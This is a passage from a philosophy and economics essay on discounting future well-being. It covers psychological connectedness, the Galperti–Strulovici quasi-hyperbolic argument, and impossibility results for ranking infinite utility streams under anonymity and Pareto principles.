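Some philosophers offer a reason for discounting that does not depend on delay itself. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between a person's earlier and later selves, such as shared memories, intentions and character. These connections usually weaken over time. If a person has less reason to care about a later self who is less connected to her, she may reasonably care less about her distant future. Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have defended similar views.

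McMahan asks us to imagine a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years but would erase her memories and radically change her personality. He thinks most of us would doubt that she should take it, and he attributes this doubt to her weak connection to the person she would become.

If all the years are equally good, refusing the treatment for this reason means giving each later year less than a twelfth of the usual weight. Podgorski tests such weights with a different patient, Jekyll, who must take a pill that will temporarily remove his memories and alter his personality. He also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours while the pill is working. At a twelfth of the usual weight, the two hours count as ten minutes, so Jekyll should choose the longer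 operation. Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the shorter one.

Someone who refuses McMahan's treatment might have another reason, such as wanting to finish her current projects or spend time with people she loves while she still remembers them. Such a reason would not make later pain matter less. Podgorski also observes that we don't usually think a stranger's pain matters less because the stranger has different beliefs.

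Dale Dorsey compares concern for our near-future selves with the special concern we have for friends and family. But many of the usual grounds for partiality do not apply to them. We may owe our parents gratitude for what they have done, but next week's self has not done anything for us yet. The fact that we care more about that self does not justify the extra concern either, just as a preference for people with green eyes does not justify favouring them.

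Even if some view of this kind is right, it does not support a fixed discount for delay. A student who expects to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her old opinions may be more connected to the person she will be in ten years than to the person she will be in two. Illness can also weaken these connections suddenly. If the weights depend on such connections, there is no reason to expect them to fall by the same proportion each year.

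Suppose a person believes, after careful thought, that well-being in her old age should count half as much because she will be so different by then. This discount does not belong in the probabilities, because it is not a risk, or in U, because it does not concern how pleasant her old age will be. Setting p to zero would give her old age full weight, which she has considered and rejected, so f(0, U) would misrepresent her considered values.

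### Counting later well-being twice

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, give a different reason why someone who takes the future seriously might still not weight all dates equally. Suppose you have won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks. Next week you will already be better off because you care about the trip. In the standard model, today you either ignore that gain in next week's well-being or care about the trip only through its effect on next week's self. Galperti and Strulovici think a fully forward-looking person cares directly about her overall well-being at every later date, and that her well-being at each date includes her concern for the dates after it.

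A later pleasure then affects today's well-being in more than one way. Suppose she gives next year's overall well-being a weight of 0.665 and the following year's a weight of 0.190. A pleasure two years away counts for 0.190 directly. It also counts for 0.665 × 0.665, or 0.442, because next year's self will care about it, which brings the total to 0.632. Pleasures one and two years away therefore get weights of 0.665 and 0.632, the same quasi-hyperbolic weights with which the saver planned to buy a kitchen and then booked a holiday.

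She reverses her plan because only today's self cares about the second year directly, in addition to the concern that next year's self has for it. Galperti and Strulovici prove that a person of this kind with time-invariant preferences is time consistent only if she has no direct concern for well-being beyond the next period.

This makes "no discounting" ambiguous. If she gives each later year's overall well-being as much weight as this year's pleasure, the pleasures of this year and the next four have weights of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. She would then give up 7 units of pleasure now for one unit in four years. To weight the pleasures equally, as f(0, U) does, she has to give next year's overall well-being full weight and have no direct concern for any year after that.

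A critic could reply that these weights count the same benefit twice. Any enjoyment she will get next week from looking forward to Hawaii belongs in U for that week, and her judgement next week that the trip is worth having is not a further benefit. A person who noticed this might stop counting the judgement as one, and her reversals would then stop too. The model therefore explains present bias without assuming that people neglect the future, but it gives no strong reason to think the bias would survive reflection. Galperti and Strulovici, however, suggest that the quasi-hyperbolic ranking may be a better standard of welfare than the exponential one, because it takes account of well-being at every later date.

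### Adding up an endless future

Suppose reflection does lead someone to weight all dates equally. If she lives for eighty years, f(0, U) is the sum of her well-being in each year. But her considered values may also cover future generations, and there may be no last generation. If well-being is 1 at every date forever, the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite if well-being is 2 at the first date and 1 at every later date, although this second future is clearly better.

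The *overtaking rule* avoids this problem by comparing running totals. One stream is better than another if its running total stays higher from some date on. If the totals stay equal from some date on, the streams are equally good. The table shows how the rule treats two pairs of streams.

| Stream of well-being | Total after 1 date | 2 dates | 3 dates | 4 dates | 5 dates | 6 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
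| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The second stream is always 1 ahead of the first, so it is better. The last two keep exchanging the lead, so the rule does not rank them. We could instead discount both streams and take the limit of the difference between them as the discount shrinks towards zero (as δ approaches 1), an approach similar to Blackwell's. The difference between the first two streams is 1 at every discount. The difference between the last two is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which shrinks to zero, so this approach ranks them as equal.

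The overtaking rule treats dates alike in the limited sense that rearranging well-being among finitely many dates never changes how good a stream is. Economists call this requirement *anonymity*. We cannot extend it to every rearrangement of infinitely many dates if we also want an improvement at any single date to make a stream better. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, yet the second is better at the second date and nowhere worse.

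Anonymity alone is easy to satisfy. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out that a function that gives every stream the same value does so. The difficulty is combining anonymity with the *strong Pareto* principle, which says that a stream is better if it is better at at least one date and worse at none. According to Dubey and colleagues, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking of all streams can satisfy both when well-being may take any value from 0 to 1. Continuity here means roughly that changes in well-being cannot overturn a strict preference if they stay within some small limit at every date.

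Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra went further in 2003, proving that no function, continuous or not, can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto, even if well-being can take only two values. Dubey and colleagues use a similar method to prove a stronger result. A simplified version of their argument follows.

Suppose there were such a function W, and let well-being be 0 or 1 at each date. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assign one to each date. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at every date whose fraction is below r and a 0 elsewhere. Let z(r) be x(r) with one of its 0s changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, W(z(r)) is higher than W(x(r)).

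For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does and at infinitely many other dates. If the extra 1 in z(r) falls where x(s) has a 0, we can swap it with a 0 in z(r) at a date where x(s) has a 1. By anonymity, this does not change the value of z(r). Then x(s) is nowhere worse than the rearranged stream and is better at infinitely many dates, so W(x(s)) is higher than W(z(r)). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r.

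So each number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. But we can put all the fractions in a single list, and Georg Cantor proved that we cannot do this for the numbers between 0 and 1. So W cannot exist.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking of all streams satisfies both principles, even though no function can represent it. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that certain objects exist without saying how to construct them. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that no such ranking can be constructed explicitly, so a person could not consult one when making a decision.

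We can recover a utility function if we require less than strong Pareto. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) is about ranking streams by their long-run average. But the averages of 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 1, 1, … both approach 1, so a ranking by the average alone treats the streams as equally good, even though the second is better in the first period.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require only that one stream be better than another if it is worse at no date and better at all but finitely many. They prove that a function can satisfy both this requirement and anonymity exactly when the possible levels of well-being contain no subset ordered like the integers (..., -1, 0, 1, ...). Any finite set of levels meets this condition, but the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 does not. The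 function they construct is also stationary.

However, it differs greatly from an undiscounted sum. When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it first compares how many dates have the lowest level, then how many have the next lowest, and it ignores everything above the first level that occurs infinitely often. It therefore gives 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 1, 1, … the same value. It also ranks a future with 1 at the first date and 100 at every later date below a future with 2 at every date. Few people who added up the benefits of these two futures would accept that ranking.

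These results matter less if humanity will probably die out eventually. With a known, constant risk of extinction each year, expected total well-being is finite even without pure time preference. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, a steady well-being of 1 a year has an expected total of about 1,000. But if the risk is unknown and our beliefs about it are like those in Sozou's model, the chance of survival falls so slowly that the expected total is infinite again. The total is also infinite for someone who discounts by 1/(1 + kt), so an everyday function with hyperbolic weights cannot give a finite value to an endless stream of equal benefits either.

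An exponential discounter can add up the utilities in an endless future at any positive discount rate, however small. If she came to weight all dates equally, she could no longer use her earlier function, at least for endless futures. She could still use the overtaking rule and leave some pairs of futures unranked, but then there would be no single number f(0, U) for each future.
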